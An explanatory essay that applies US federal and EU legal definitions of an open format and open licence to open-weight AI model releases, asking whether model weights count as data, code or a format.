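# Government definitions of an open format, applied to open-weight AI models

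## What an open-format rule is for, and what an open-weight release contains

US federal policy defines an open format as one that lets anyone read published information on any computer, process it with software and reuse it without restriction. The definition comes from the *Open Government Directive*, a memorandum that Orszag, then director of the White House budget office (OMB), sent to the heads of federal departments and agencies on 8 December 2009.

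AI developers such as Meta and DeepSeek also use the word "open" for models whose weights they put online. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and they determine its output. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence and whatever else is released with them. The federal definition binds agencies, not these companies, so applying it to a private release is an analogy. It applies directly only when an agency itself holds or releases a model.

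### Files, formats and specifications

Suppose an education department puts the same table of schools online in two files, with a school's name, town and number of pupils on each row. For the first file, a clerk prints the table, scans the pages and saves the scan as a PDF. For the second, another clerk exports the table from a spreadsheet as CSV (comma-separated values).

Each clerk has made a file containing that day's figures. A file format is the set of rules for laying out data in a file. According to data.govt.nz, the New Zealand government's data site, the ending of a file's name usually shows which format it follows. A specification describes a format in writing, so that anyone can build software that reads and writes files in that format. The usual reference for CSV is *Common Format and MIME Type for Comma-Separated Values (CSV) Files* (Shafranovich, 2005), whose rules fill about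 two pages. Each record goes on its own line, with commas between the fields. Every line should have the same number of fields, and a field that contains a comma goes inside double quotes.

A format can be widely used for years without a specification. Spreadsheet programs had been exchanging CSV files for "quite some time" when Shafranovich found that nobody had formally documented the format. As a result, programs handled some details differently, and some did not use double quotes at all. Shafranovich offered his text only as an attempt at a common definition.

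The clerk's scanned PDF is in a format that Adobe released as an open standard in 2008 and that free software can open on any system, but the file contains a picture of a table. A program that tries to add up the pupils finds no numbers until another program has estimated the digits from the image. Hendler and Pardo, in a primer for the federal site Data.gov, compare this to a magazine cover, where a computer can display the photograph but can process only the barcode. They write that scanning rows of figures makes them digitally accessible but not machine readable.

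A file in an open format can still be hard to use. Open Knowledge, which maintains a definition of open data, considers a national budget published as a PDF and concludes that the format counts as open but the form is inconvenient for tables. Hendler and Pardo draw this distinction less clearly. They quote the 2009 definition, which requires machine readability, and say that every format they discuss meets it, including PDF, though they also describe PDF as mainly human readable. A writer at Freedom to Tinker, a technology policy blog, pointed out in 2010 that all digital data is machine-readable in some sense and that how easy it is to use varies widely.

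One weakness of CSV is that the format doesn't specify what a column means, or that "Alaska" in one table and "AK" in another are the same place, so somebody has to supply that information separately.

### Why governments wanted open formats

Governments keep much of their information in documents that staff wrote with commercial software. If the software's maker does not publish the file format's specification, access to those documents depends on the maker. In the worst case, according to the Open Data Manual's *File Formats*, only certain software packages can read the information, and those may be too expensive or become obsolete. The usual advice is therefore to choose a format that more programs can open, and the Sunlight Foundation's *Open Data Policy Guidelines* give the common example of using CSV instead of Excel's XLS.

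Librarians had a particular stake in open formats, since they keep records long after the software that made them has gone. Free Government Information, a site run by government-documents librarians, welcomed the 2009 directive because proprietary formats are hard to preserve and reuse, and open ones would make preservation cheaper. It also read the directive as ruling out digital locks and licensing restrictions on what agencies publish. Open formats also help everyone else reuse the data. Hendler and Pardo observe that a very large data set conveys little to a person looking at it until somebody has analysed or charted it. Outsiders can do that only if they get the data in a form that software can process.

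Orszag gave the purposes as accountability, informed public participation and economic opportunity. He issued the directive on an instruction that President Obama (2009) gave in *Memorandum on Transparency and Open Government* on his first full day in office. Obama added that the independent agencies "should comply" with the directive and that his memorandum created no right enforceable in court. The directive required each agency to publish, within 45 days and in an open format, at least three high-value data sets that were not already online or downloadable. More generally, agencies should use open formats as far as practicable, subject to valid limits such as privacy, confidentiality and security.

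The definition has three criteria:

- A format is platform independent if people can use it without owning one particular make of computer, operating system or program.
- It is machine readable if software can pick out the data and process them.
- The public must receive the information free of restrictions that would impede its reuse.

That last criterion concerns the terms of publication more than the layout of any file, and this distinction will matter a good deal for AI models. Congress wrote its own version of the rule into the OPEN Government Data Act, signed in January 2019, and agencies now work from OMB's *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (2025). The National Archives reports on its *Open Data* page that it published a plan based on this guidance in August 2025.

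### What a developer uploads

A model release is a folder of files, usually hosted on the website of the company Hugging Face. PaddleNLP's *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct Files* lists the fifteen files for a small model that Meta released in 2024. Four of them hold the weights and total about 15 gigabytes. The other eleven total about 11 megabytes, but the weights are useless without some of them. Recent releases are far bigger but are organized similarly. In April 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published V4-Pro as dozens of weights files, most of them 13.9 gigabytes each, with a few small files and three folders named assets, encoding and inference.

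The simplest way to see what the parts do is to follow a question through them.

Before a model processes a user's question, the chat template wraps each message in markers that show whether the speaker is the operator who sets the ground rules, the user or the assistant. The template for SmolLM, a small model from Hugging Face, also inserts a default opening line that gives the model its name. Without the template, the weights still produce text, but the input is not in the format used in training. Replies get worse, or the model continues past the end of its own turn and writes the user's next message. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) cites several experiments in which even slight differences in a prompt changed a model's behaviour.

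DeepSeek leaves out the standard template and instead provides Python scripts in the encoding folder, one to turn a conversation into the right string of text and another to parse the model's output. It did the same with its August 2026 release, which supersedes the April preview, according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026). Anyone whose software expects a template has to run those scripts or rewrite them.

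The next component is the tokenizer, which cuts text into short pieces and replaces each piece with a number, its position in a fixed list. It also turns the model's output numbers back into text. Each model's weights work with one such list, so nobody can give the model meaningful input without the tokenizer. Using one from an unrelated model produces gibberish because the same number stands for a different piece of text.

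The numbers then pass through the model, which requires three parts of the folder. The configuration file holds the dimensions. *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (jifengwu2k, 2026) gives an example for a Llama model, in which the file names the model family and specifies 32 layers, 32 attention heads (units that relate each piece of text to the others) and a width of 4,096 numbers. Software could work out some of these values from the weights, but not the number of heads, because a width of 4,096 divides into 32 heads of 128 or 64 heads of 64, and the same weights file fits both. If the configuration file is missing, someone has to find that number elsewhere or guess it.

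The weights files contain the numbers the model computes with, now mostly in a format named safetensors. Without them, only the model's structure remains, and somebody would have to train the model again. For the leading models, training costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026).

The instructions for what to multiply by what, and in which order, are in the deployment code, not in either of these. A release without that code can look more complete than it is. For a well-known design such as Llama, jifengwu2k explains, the folder has no such code. It is already on the user's computer, in Hugging Face's Transformers library, which reads the family name in the configuration file and picks the matching program. For a design that the library does not include, the developer has to add Python files to the folder,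 and the user has to turn on the "trust_remote_code" option, which downloads and runs them. Other programs for running models mostly handle a fixed list of designs. If a new model comes without code and no existing software supports its design, nobody can run it until a programmer reconstructs the method from the developer's papers.

The two remaining items, the model card and the licence, play no part in the computation. A model card describes how a model was made, its uses and its limits. A model runs without one, but the user then has to guess at things the developer could have stated. For example, DeepSeek's card for V4 recommends settings for the randomness of the output and, for its most intensive reasoning mode, a minimum context length (the amount of text the model can take in at once). The licence sets out what the downloader may do. If it is missing, the files still work, but the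 downloader has no stated permission to copy, adapt or pass them on. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, a short and permissive software licence, while the Llama folder has a licence and a separate use policy.

### What stays behind

Developers usually don't release the training data or training code, which is why Bengio and colleagues prefer "open-weight" to "open source" for most public releases. They usually don't release intermediate checkpoints either, which are copies of the weights saved during training that researchers can use to trace when an ability appeared. DeepSeek is a partial exception on checkpoints, since it also publishes "base" versions of V4, saved after the first long stage of training and before the later refinement.

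The V4 release includes much less information about training data. The V4 card puts the quantity at more than 32 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that a tokenizer produces). DeepSeek's technical documentation (2026) divides the material for the first stage into public internet data and data licensed from third parties, but names no data set in either group. A person with the whole V4 folder can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it or check what went into it.

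### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

The public gets no folder with a closed model. Users send text to a company's servers through a website or an API, a connection for other software, and receive text back. They can't see how the text is processed, and the process can change. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of identifying prime numbers in which GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's scores moved by as much as 60% between March and June 2023. Neither GPT-3.5 version in that test is still available, so nobody can repeat the test on them.

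Weights stay the same once someone has downloaded them. According to the NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, a release also lets people adapt the model to purposes its developer never planned for and run it on their own machines without sharing their data, and the developer cannot monitor their use or take the weights back. DeepSeek offers V4 both as a download under the MIT licence and through its own API under separate terms of service, so "open" describes how people get a model at least as much as the model itself.

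Researchers disagree about what an open-weight release must contain. Bengio and colleagues call a model open-weight if the public can download its weights. Michaelov and colleagues also require the tokenizer, a full description of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input.

Fully open models go further, with weights, data and code all free to download and no restrictions on use. In Bengio and colleagues' classification, BLOOM, from the research collaboration BigScience, falls just short because its licence restricts use, although its weights, data and code are all available. The same classification labels both Llama 4 and DeepSeek's earlier R1 model "open-weight", although Llama's licence is restrictive, so readers can infer little about permissions from the label.

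A download link alone does not meet the 2009 definition. A scanned table fails the criterion of machine readability, and a record in one company's unpublished format fails that of platform independence. Which of the three criteria does a folder of weights, settings, scripts and licence terms meet?

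## How the legal definition changed between 2009 and 2025

Under the 2009 directive, a model file is not in an open format if its contents have a restrictive licence. Such a file can qualify under the 2025 guidance because OMB now tests the format and the licence separately.

### The 2009 definition

Besides platform independence and machine readability, Orszag required that an open format reach people "without restrictions that would impede the re-use of that information".

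The most important words in that phrase are "that information", which means whatever the agency publishes. Orszag took the definition of "information" from an older OMB circular, where it includes facts, data and opinions in any medium. The test therefore covers both a file's layout and the terms for reusing its contents. A CSV file of school addresses is in an open format if anyone may reuse the addresses, but not if the agency forbids people to copy them.

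The requirement that an open format be available without restrictions seems to cover the terms on published information as well as the format itself. The librarians at Free Government Information read it that way at the time. The directive's only other rule about licences is an instruction in the attachment for agencies to mark clearly what the public may do with teaching materials. If the definition didn't cover the terms on published information, hardly anything in the directive would, which would be odd in a document meant to promote reuse. A lawyer could still argue for a narrower reading, because grammatically the format is what must be available without restrictions. Only restrictions on the format would then count, such as a patent that stops people from writing software to open it.

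Orszag also said agencies should use formats that people can retrieve and download, and that common web search tools can index and search. This is a condition on publishing, not part of the definition. It suits documents and tables better than weights, because a search engine can index a model's download page and model card, but a file of several billion numbers contains nothing to match against a query.

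### How the format and the licence came apart

The split between format and licence is older than the 2025 guidance. *Open Data Policy* (OMB memorandum M-13-13), issued by Burwell, VanRoekel and colleagues in May 2013, listed seven principles for open data and covered formats and licences under separate principles. Under "Accessible", formats should be machine readable, non-proprietary and publicly available, with no restrictions on their use. Under "Reusable", data should have an open licence that places no restrictions on their use, so restricted data now failed this principle whatever their format.

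The 2013 list omits platform independence. "Non-proprietary" is not an exact substitute, because a company can own a format that opens on every operating system, and a format that nobody owns may still work with only one program.

Burwell and colleagues also added a principle called "Described", under which agencies should tell users enough about the data for them to understand its strengths, weaknesses and limits, and how to process it. A model card serves a similar purpose for an AI model. Under another principle, "Complete", agencies should publish data as they collected it, in the finest detail that is practicable and lawful.

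In 2016 the Senate took up a bill, S. 2852, with a different definition. Under the committee's text in the Congressional Record (2016), an open format has to follow an open standard that a standards organization maintains, and it has to be free of restrictions that "would impede use or reuse". This wording is close to Orszag's but omits "that information", so it tests the format or its standard, not the contents. The bill made machine readability and an open licence (or public-domain status) separate conditions for "open Government data". It did not mention platform independence.

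Congress left the bill's definition of "open format" out of the final law. The OPEN Government Data Act added nine terms to the US Code's *Definitions* (2018) for federal information policy, including "data asset", "machine-readable" and "open license", but not "open format". The Act's main requirements still use the phrase. Each agency must keep every data asset in an open format, and must also keep each public data asset under an open licence and as an "open Government data asset".

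To count as an open Government data asset, a public data asset has to meet four conditions:

- It is machine readable.
- It is available in an open format, or could be.
- No restrictions impede its use or reuse, other than intellectual property rights.
- It follows an open standard that a standards organization maintains.

The last two conditions closely match the Senate bill's conditions for a format. Orszag's phrase about restrictions had applied to the information in 2009 and to the format in 2016. It now applied to the data asset, with an exception for intellectual property that Orszag had not made.

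The Act's definition of an open licence doesn't cover every use, which matters more for models than for tables. In 2013, Burwell and colleagues told agencies to let people copy, publish, distribute, transmit, adapt or "otherwise" use information, for commercial purposes or not. The Act's list is similar and adds "citing", but it drops "otherwise" using and doesn't mention commercial purposes. Read literally, the list would let a licence forbid people to run a model for certain purposes, as long as everyone could still copy and adapt it. This rarely matters for a table of schools, since people can do little with it except copy it, analyse it and publish the results. But people run models, and many use restrictions limit the purposes they can run them for. OMB reads the definition more broadly, as calling for "maximum access, use, and reuse" with few or no restrictions.

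The new definitions took effect in July 2019, 180 days after 14 January. From then on, the law used the term "open format" without defining it, and agencies had only the older OMB documents for guidance. OMB replaced M-13-13 more than five years later.

### What the 2025 guidance tests

OMB supplied the missing definition on 15 January 2025. An open format is now a platform-independent, machine-readable file format for storing digital data. It must be available to the public at no cost and with "no restrictions on copying, publishing, distributing, transmitting, citing, or adapting such format".

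OMB seems to have adapted this definition from the Act's definition of an open licence, which has the same condition on cost and the same six verbs. OMB's version ends with "such format" instead of "such asset". Most neighbouring definitions in the memorandum quote the US Code and cite the paragraph, but this one has no citation, which is consistent with Congress having left the term undefined.

The conditions on cost and restrictions now concern only the format. They cover whether anyone can write software that reads and writes it, copy its specification or make a variant, without paying or asking permission. The terms on the contents fall under the open-licence test. Agencies record the format and the licence in separate fields of their data inventories, the public lists of what data they hold.

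A practical reason for the split is that the Act requires open formats for all of an agency's data assets, including confidential ones that nobody outside the agency will see. OMB explains that a data asset can be in an open format "even if it is only accessible by that agency's employees". The 2009 wording excludes such assets because it makes public availability part of the definition. It also means that CSV is an open format when it holds a public table but not when it holds a confidential one. Under the 2025 wording, whether CSV is open doesn't depend on which table it holds.

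In 2009, a reader who saw the phrase "in an open format" could expect to be free to reuse the contents. Now an agency can accurately use the phrase for files that nobody outside the agency may copy. An AI developer who borrowed the federal term could likewise use it for a release with a restrictive licence.

OMB's examples of open formats are CSV and TSV (tab-separated values), JSON and XML for structured records, SQL for databases, and GeoPackage for maps. Its examples of proprietary formats include Excel spreadsheets, Access databases and the geodatabases of the mapping company Esri. Agencies may keep using proprietary formats, but they should also offer the data in an open one. An open format no longer has to let search tools index its contents. Instead, OMB makes data findable through the Federal Data Catalog on Data.gov, which lists agencies' data assets for people and search engines.

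The open-licence test is stricter than many people would expect. OMB concludes that the Creative Commons attribution licence, which requires only that users credit the owner, is not technically an open licence. It will still accept a researcher's data set released under that licence if the agency notes the licence and the researcher's name in its inventory. By the same logic, the MIT licence that DeepSeek uses for V4 would not meet the definition, because people who pass on copies have to include the copyright notice. OMB's examples of suitable terms include MIT-0, a version of the licence without that condition. Few people would call the MIT licence restrictive, so a sensible comparison has to separate requirements to give credit from bans on some users or uses.

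### One set of weights under both definitions

Suppose a federal weather agency pays a contractor for a forecasting model and puts the weights on its website. The weights are in safetensors, a format anyone may implement without paying. The contractor's licence lets anyone download them for research but forbids commercial users to copy or adapt them. Private ownership alone would not exempt the weights from the rules, since OMB treats even a purchased database with privately owned contents as a possible data asset. This example assumes for now that weights also count as data.

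The release does not meet the 2009 definition, whatever the quality of its file format, because the licence impedes reuse. For example, it prevents a company from building a flood-warning service on the model.

Under the 2025 definition, the release can pass the open-format test because nobody needs the contractor's permission to write software for safetensors or make a variant of it. The model's licence doesn't change that. The format must also be platform independent and machine readable, and it isn't obvious that weights meet either requirement.

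The release then fails the open-licence test, because the contractor has not given everyone a guarantee that they may copy and adapt the weights.

Data can also be free of copyright restrictions but in the wrong format. If the agency's own staff draw a map of weather stations and save it only as an Esri geodatabase, the problem is the format, since US copyright generally doesn't apply to what federal employees produce in their jobs. In 2009 both cases would have had the same label, "not in an open format", though the first needs a lawyer to fix it and the second only needs someone to export the file to an open format.

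An agency can fail the test without breaking a rule, because OMB exempts data assets that the agency cannot practicably offer under an open licence. OMB also tells agencies, as far as they can, to acquire data without restrictions that prevent open licensing, so the weather agency's best chance to get open terms was when it wrote the contract.

OMB complicates the example by warning in its guidance that intellectual property rights, contract terms or other use restrictions may make it "impossible or excessively costly" to keep a data asset in an open format. This makes more sense as a practical warning than as a sign that the licence is part of the format test. If the contractor had delivered the weights in its own unpublished format, and the contract forbade the agency to convert them, that restriction on the contents would keep the agency from using an open format. Weights that arrive in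 safetensors need no conversion. However, OMB gives no example to settle the point, and a cautious official could read the passage more strictly.

### Minnesota and the European Union

A test that concerns only the format is older than the federal directive. The Minnesota Legislature's *HF 176*, a bill from 2007, would have required the state to create and keep all its documents in an open format based on XML from July 2008. The bill set four criteria for the format:

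- It works across different platforms and applications, inside and outside government.
- Its full specification is public and free of royalties.
- More than one vendor has implemented it.
- An open industry organization controls it, with an inclusive process for changing the standard.

None of these criteria concerns the terms for using a document's contents, so the weather model's licence would be irrelevant. The third has no counterpart in the federal definitions. It can be checked by looking for software that already reads the format, whereas a format can meet the 2025 definition even if no one has written a second program for it. Under the bill, the state was also not to move to any format that only one organization was using.

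Minnesota never adopted this version of the bill, so its four criteria are useful for comparison but were never a legal test. The legislature amended the bill to require a study of electronic documents, with a report due in January 2008. In that report, the state said the original bill called for all government documents to be in "a particular file format". That seems fair because, although the criteria are general, the bill also required the state to accept files in "open document format for office applications", the name of a specific standard.

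The EU stayed much closer to Orszag's wording. Article 2 of the Open Data Directive (Directive 2019/1024) defines an open format as a platform-independent file format available to the public "without any restriction that impedes the re-use of documents". It defines a document as any content in any medium, and re-use can be commercial.

The EU does not require an open format to be machine readable. It defines a machine-readable format separately, and in more detail than the US does, as one that lets software easily identify, recognise and extract specific data, including "individual statements of fact". A scanned table of schools saved as a PDF can therefore be in an open format in the EU without being machine readable. The same file fails both the 2009 and 2025 US definitions of an open format.

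The weather model's format could pass the EU definition, although the wording points towards a fail, as in 2009, because the model's licence impedes reuse of the document. Unlike Orszag's directive, the EU directive has separate rules on licences. According to COMMUNIA's *What the Digital Omnibus means for Open Data* (2026), a brief from an association that campaigns for the public domain, the EU directive allows licence conditions as long as they do not discriminate, and lets public bodies charge the marginal cost of supplying data. It would be strange to regulate such conditions separately if any condition that impeded reuse disqualified the format. The narrow reading, on which only restrictions on the format count, is therefore more plausible for the EU directive than for Orszag's. On that reading, the model's licence falls under the licensing rules and does not disqualify the format.

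### What is in force in December 2026

The definitions in the OPEN Government Data Act, a US statute, bind agencies until Congress changes them. The 2025 guidance is easier to undo because OMB can withdraw a memorandum itself, as it did with M-13-13. OMB issued the guidance five days before a new president took office, which might have made it more likely to be withdrawn, but the National Archives published a plan based on it that August. The plan is good evidence that the guidance survived the change of administration, but weaker evidence that it is still in force in December 2026.

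It is less clear whether the 2009 directive still applies. OMB does not mention it in the sentence that rescinds M-13-13. But the Act and the 2025 guidance now cover the same subject, and an agency deciding whether a data asset is in an open format would look to the newer definition. The 2009 wording remains useful mainly because it covers permission to reuse, which is what most people have in mind when they call something open.

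The Open Data Directive (Directive 2019/1024) still applies in the EU, but legislators are working on its repeal. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. The full title of the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) lists the directive among the laws it would repeal. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the package would merge the directive's rules into the Data Act. The law firm Kennedys, in *Repeals effected by the Digital Omnibus Regulation proposal*, also describes the repeals as consolidation rather than a retreat from the old laws' aims.

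COMMUNIA disagrees, arguing that the proposal weakens the principle of "open by default" because it would let public bodies charge more and set different licence conditions for different kinds of user. Some AI model licences similarly set different terms depending on who the user is or how large its business is.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). It had yet to hold talks with the Parliament, according to White's report for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Those talks may take a while, as the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* on 7 December that negotiations within the Parliament had paused because of divisions in its largest group, the centre-right EPP.

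### The criteria for a released model

Six criteria come out of these texts. The first three make up an open format in the 2025 sense.

| Criterion | What it requires | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Machine readable | A computer can easily process the data without human intervention and without loss of meaning | All the federal texts; a separate definition in the EU |
| Platform independent | People can use the format without one particular make of computer, operating system or program | 2009 directive, 2025 guidance, EU directive; similar wording in the Minnesota bill |
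| Free format | Anyone may copy and adapt the format, at no cost | 2025 guidance; similar conditions in the 2013 policy and the Minnesota bill |
| Open terms on the contents | Anyone may copy, distribute and adapt the data, at no cost | The Act and the 2025 guidance, as an open licence; the 2009 directive, as freedom from restrictions on reuse |
| Open standard | The data follow a standard that the public can freely access, use and share, and that a standards organization maintains | The Act and the 2025 guidance; the 2016 bill, for formats |
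| Documentation | Users have enough information to understand the data's limits and to process them | 2013 policy; partly in the Act, through the descriptions that agencies put in their inventories |

Only some of these terms have a firm legal meaning. Congress defined machine readability and the open licence, and OMB defined an open standard in a single line. Neither the 2009 directive nor the list of definitions in the 2025 guidance defines platform independence, so the table uses its ordinary meaning. People could therefore disagree about whether a model is platform independent if it runs on any operating system but only with one manufacturer's chips.

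The criteria also differ in whether they apply to the file format or to its contents. A developer who uses safetensors gets a free format because other people designed it and gave it away, but the developer chooses the terms on the contents. Every criterion applies only to data or to a file format that holds data, so an agency with a folder of weights must first decide whether the weights are data.

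## Whether model weights count as data, code or a format

On the most natural reading of US law, model weights are data. OMB's guidance on AI also classes them as code, but an agency can apply both labels to the same file because the rules on data don't exempt code. Weights are the data stored in a file format, not the format itself.

Neither Congress nor OMB has ever stated outright that model weights are data, so the answer has to come from definitions written mostly with tables and documents in mind.

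### Weights as information and data

The question is easier to answer for a very small model. Suppose a river agency compares ten years of rainfall and water levels and finds that the river stands at 1.2 metres in dry weather and rises 0.4 metres for every 10 centimetres of rain. It publishes those two numbers in a CSV file. Anyone can use them to forecast that 20 centimetres of rain will bring the river to 2 metres.

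Most people would call that file data, but the two numbers are also weights. The agency found them by fitting a formula to past examples, and they determine the forecast for any amount of rain. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (memorandum M-25-21, 2025) defines a model weight as a numerical parameter in an AI model that helps determine its outputs. Under the memorandum, no system is too simple or has too few parameters to count as AI. DeepSeek's V4 has far more weights than the river model, but the definitions of information and data do not depend on quantity.

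The 2009 directive is the easiest to satisfy. Orszag borrowed a definition of information that covers any communication or representation of knowledge in any medium, including numerical forms. The river agency's numbers represent knowledge about a river. A weather model's weights represent how the atmosphere tends to behave, and a language model's weights hold enough knowledge about the world for the model to answer history questions without looking anything up. OMB warns agencies that AI models may reveal sensitive details of the data used to train them, which is possible only if the weights retain some of those details.

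The definition covers representation as well as communication, so a weight isn't excluded just because a person who finds 0.0173 in the middle of a file learns nothing from it. Agencies hold plenty of information that nobody can read directly, such as raw signals from a satellite.

The OPEN Government Data Act defines data as recorded information in any form, and weights also seem to meet that definition. Federal records law offers some support. *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records* (Graham, 2026) reported the Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* as new in late August. The guidance lists "algorithms, models, or code" written by or for an agency as likely federal records. A federal record must be recorded information, the same phrase Congress used to define data, so a model that is a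 record must be recorded information too. The argument isn't conclusive, because the Archives was interpreting a different law and did not discuss weights separately from models.

The 2025 guidance is harder to satisfy. The Congressional Research Service's *Data.gov* (2026), a report for members of Congress, points out that OMB interprets "data asset" more narrowly than the Act defines it. OMB requires the data to be structured or semi-structured and to form a logical group. Its examples of structured data are tables, a database of digital images and a set of map files that share a coordinate system. Weights have at least as much structure as a database of photographs, since every number has a fixed place in a named array of known dimensions. They also form a logical group, which OMB says can be based on a shared function or purpose. The numbers in one model serve a single function, and most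 are useless without the rest.

The best argument against calling weights a data asset is that this structure reveals little about what the numbers mean. The Congressional Research Service describes structured data as the kind found in a database that clearly indicates what type of information each field contains. An array's name shows which part of the model uses the numbers, but not what any of them stands for. Agencies must also record the names and definitions of all variables in each data asset. That is easy for the river model, where one number is the dry-weather level and the other is the rise per 10 centimetres of rain. An agency with a language model could list the arrays but could not define the individual numbers. OMB gives agencies "reasonable discretion" to decide whether a collection has enough structure, so an official who wanted to leave weights out could use this argument.

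Another objection to treating weights as data is that it would cover too much. Agencies must list every data asset in their possession, whoever made it. If weights qualify, an agency that downloads Llama to summarise letters would have to add Llama to its inventory of government data. Under the Act's definition of data alone, even the word processor on an official's computer counts as data, because it is recorded information. Congress probably did not have such files in mind.

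This objection is much weaker for a model that an agency trained itself or paid someone to train. Those weights are a product of the agency's own work, and often of its own records, just as a table of river levels is. OMB also forbids agencies to narrow the term "data asset" with criteria beyond structure and grouping, so an agency can't leave a model out solely because it considers the model software.

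### Weights as code

The clearest federal classification, however, counts weights as code. In M-25-21, issued on 3 April 2025, OMB tells agencies to share with one another their custom-developed code, "including models and model weights", for AI applications in active use. The rule applies whether the agency developed the code or bought it.

The next two sentences of the memorandum are less consistent. Agencies must prioritise sharing "AI code, models, and data" across the government, in line with the OPEN Government Data Act. Here models are separate from code, and a law about data governs all three. Agencies must then, where practicable, release "AI code" as open source software in a public repository. OMB does not define "AI code", which may or may not include models. If it does, as the first sentence suggests, agencies should usually publish the models' weights. Otherwise, they only have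 to publish the programs around the models.

There are exceptions for intellectual property law, export controls, contracts and identifiable risks to national security, privacy or public safety, among other things. An agency that doesn't want to publish its weights may therefore never need to decide what the phrase means.

The argument for calling weights code is that they can replace rules programmers used to write by hand. Suppose a benefits office wants software to flag suspicious claims. A programmer could write a rule that flags any claim whose bank account appears on three others, or the office could train a model on past cases and use its weights to determine which claims to flag. Editing the rule or changing the weights changes what the software does. The river agency's two numbers would also be part of a program's code if a programmer typed them into the program instead of storing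 them in a CSV file.

The older definitions, however, fit weights badly. For the meaning of custom-developed code, M-25-21 refers agencies to the *Federal Source Code Policy*, which OMB issued in August 2016. That policy describes source code as commands in a programming language that is "meant to be read by people". Weights are not meant to be read by people, and they contain no commands. The commands are in the deployment code, which can run many different sets of weights.

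The 2016 policy also excludes computer databases from its definition of software. Federal procurement rules define a computer database as a collection of recorded information in a form that a computer can store and process. Weights fit that definition fairly well. OMB also assumed ordinary programs when it set out how to measure code. It told agencies to publish at least 20 percent of their new custom-developed code under a pilot programme, and suggested measuring the share by number of modules, cost or lines of code, which a file of weights does not have.

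Someone who argues that weights are code could compare them with a compiled program, the form of a program that a processor runs and people can't easily read. Both are the output of an earlier process and determine what a computer does. But a compiled program consists of instructions to a processor, while weights are numbers that another program multiplies. The comparison also doesn't help much with openness, since a company that wants to keep its source code private publishes the compiled program instead.

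The U.S. *SHARE IT Act*, from December 2024, may cover model weights in practice, perhaps unintentionally. It requires agencies to share custom-developed code with one another, and it defines source code as a collection of computer commands, so weights don't qualify. But agencies must also share the "artifacts" that people need to build, test and deploy the code, and nobody can deploy a program that runs a model without the model's weights. An agency that wrote such a program would therefore have good reason to share the weights with it, however it classified them. The law doesn't require publication, since a private repository open to federal employees is enough.

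M-25-21 is best understood as an instruction to share weights the way agencies share code, and it does not settle how weights should be classified for every other purpose. OMB states that the memorandum does not supersede more general federal policies. It never says that weights fall outside the Act, and its reference to the Act in the sentence on sharing models would be odd if they did. However, OMB notes that data used to develop and test AI may be a data asset and does not mention weights there, which could suggest that it does not consider weights data.

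M-25-21 still appears to be in force. The White House listed it among its memoranda in July 2026, and no later title on the list suggests a replacement. In August, the Office of Personnel Management based advice about AI in hiring on the memorandum, as Alder (2026) reported in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*.

*What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes a Department of Homeland Security directive that took effect in September 2026. The directive tells the department to share its custom-developed code, AI models and related data across the government, and to release AI code as open source software. The department's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements, so the sharing may not be reliable. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Wilkinson that the preference for open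 source could make the department more transparent. He also worried that one office would reuse a model that another had reviewed for a different mission.

### What the label changes

An agency that publishes a model has different duties depending on which label it applies.

| | If the weights are a data asset | If the weights are custom-developed code |
|---|---|---|
| File format | The agency must keep them in an open format | No specific rule |
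| Who gets them | The public, unless an exemption from disclosure applies | Other agencies, and perhaps the public where practicable |
| Terms for the public | An open licence, with no restrictions on copying, distributing or adapting | Open source terms, which let anyone use, modify and share them |
| Public listing | The agency's data inventory and the Federal Data Catalog | Published descriptions of the agency's code |

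Because the terms differ, a licence can pass the test for code and fail the one for data, or the reverse. The MIT licence is acceptable for code but fails OMB's strict test for data. A licence that forbids military use fails as open source, because OMB defined open source software in 2016 as software that anyone can use. It could still satisfy a literal reading of the Act, whose list of protected activities omits running a model.

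An agency can avoid the argument over license terms by choosing MIT-0, which satisfies the rules for both data and code. Only the data rules require an open file format, so a model in a company's unpublished format could be acceptable as shared code but not as a data asset.

### Models that federal agencies have released

In August 2023, NASA and IBM published the weights of Prithvi on Hugging Face under the Apache 2.0 licence. The model was trained on satellite images of the United States, and others can train it further to map floods or wildfire scars.

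Prithvi's Apache 2.0 licence is unobjectionable for open source software, but it would conflict with OMB's strict view of licences if the model counted as a public data asset, because it requires people who pass on copies to keep certain notices. The sharing rules in M-25-21 may not apply to Prithvi, because OMB excludes AI that agencies use for basic or applied research, unless the research is meant to produce a particular application for agency use. NASA could plausibly describe Prithvi as research. If so, the OPEN Government Data Act is more relevant to the release than M-25-21, even though the memorandum mentions weights by name.

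NASA and IBM distributed the weights as a .pt file, the usual format of the software library PyTorch. PyTorch files traditionally use a Python method called pickle, which stores small instructions for rebuilding the saved objects. A malicious pickle file can run a program on the computer that opens it. The safetensors format leaves out such instructions and holds only the numbers and their labels, so the same weights can be stored in a file that is partly code or in one that is purely data.

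Listing such a model on Data.gov would not change how people get it. The Congressional Research Service explains that Data.gov is mainly a directory, which collects descriptions of data assets that agencies store elsewhere. An entry for Prithvi would describe the model and link to its weights, making it easier to find for people who search government data but have never used Hugging Face. Agencies have considerable discretion over what they list, so the lack of an entry would not prove that an agency had classified its model as code.

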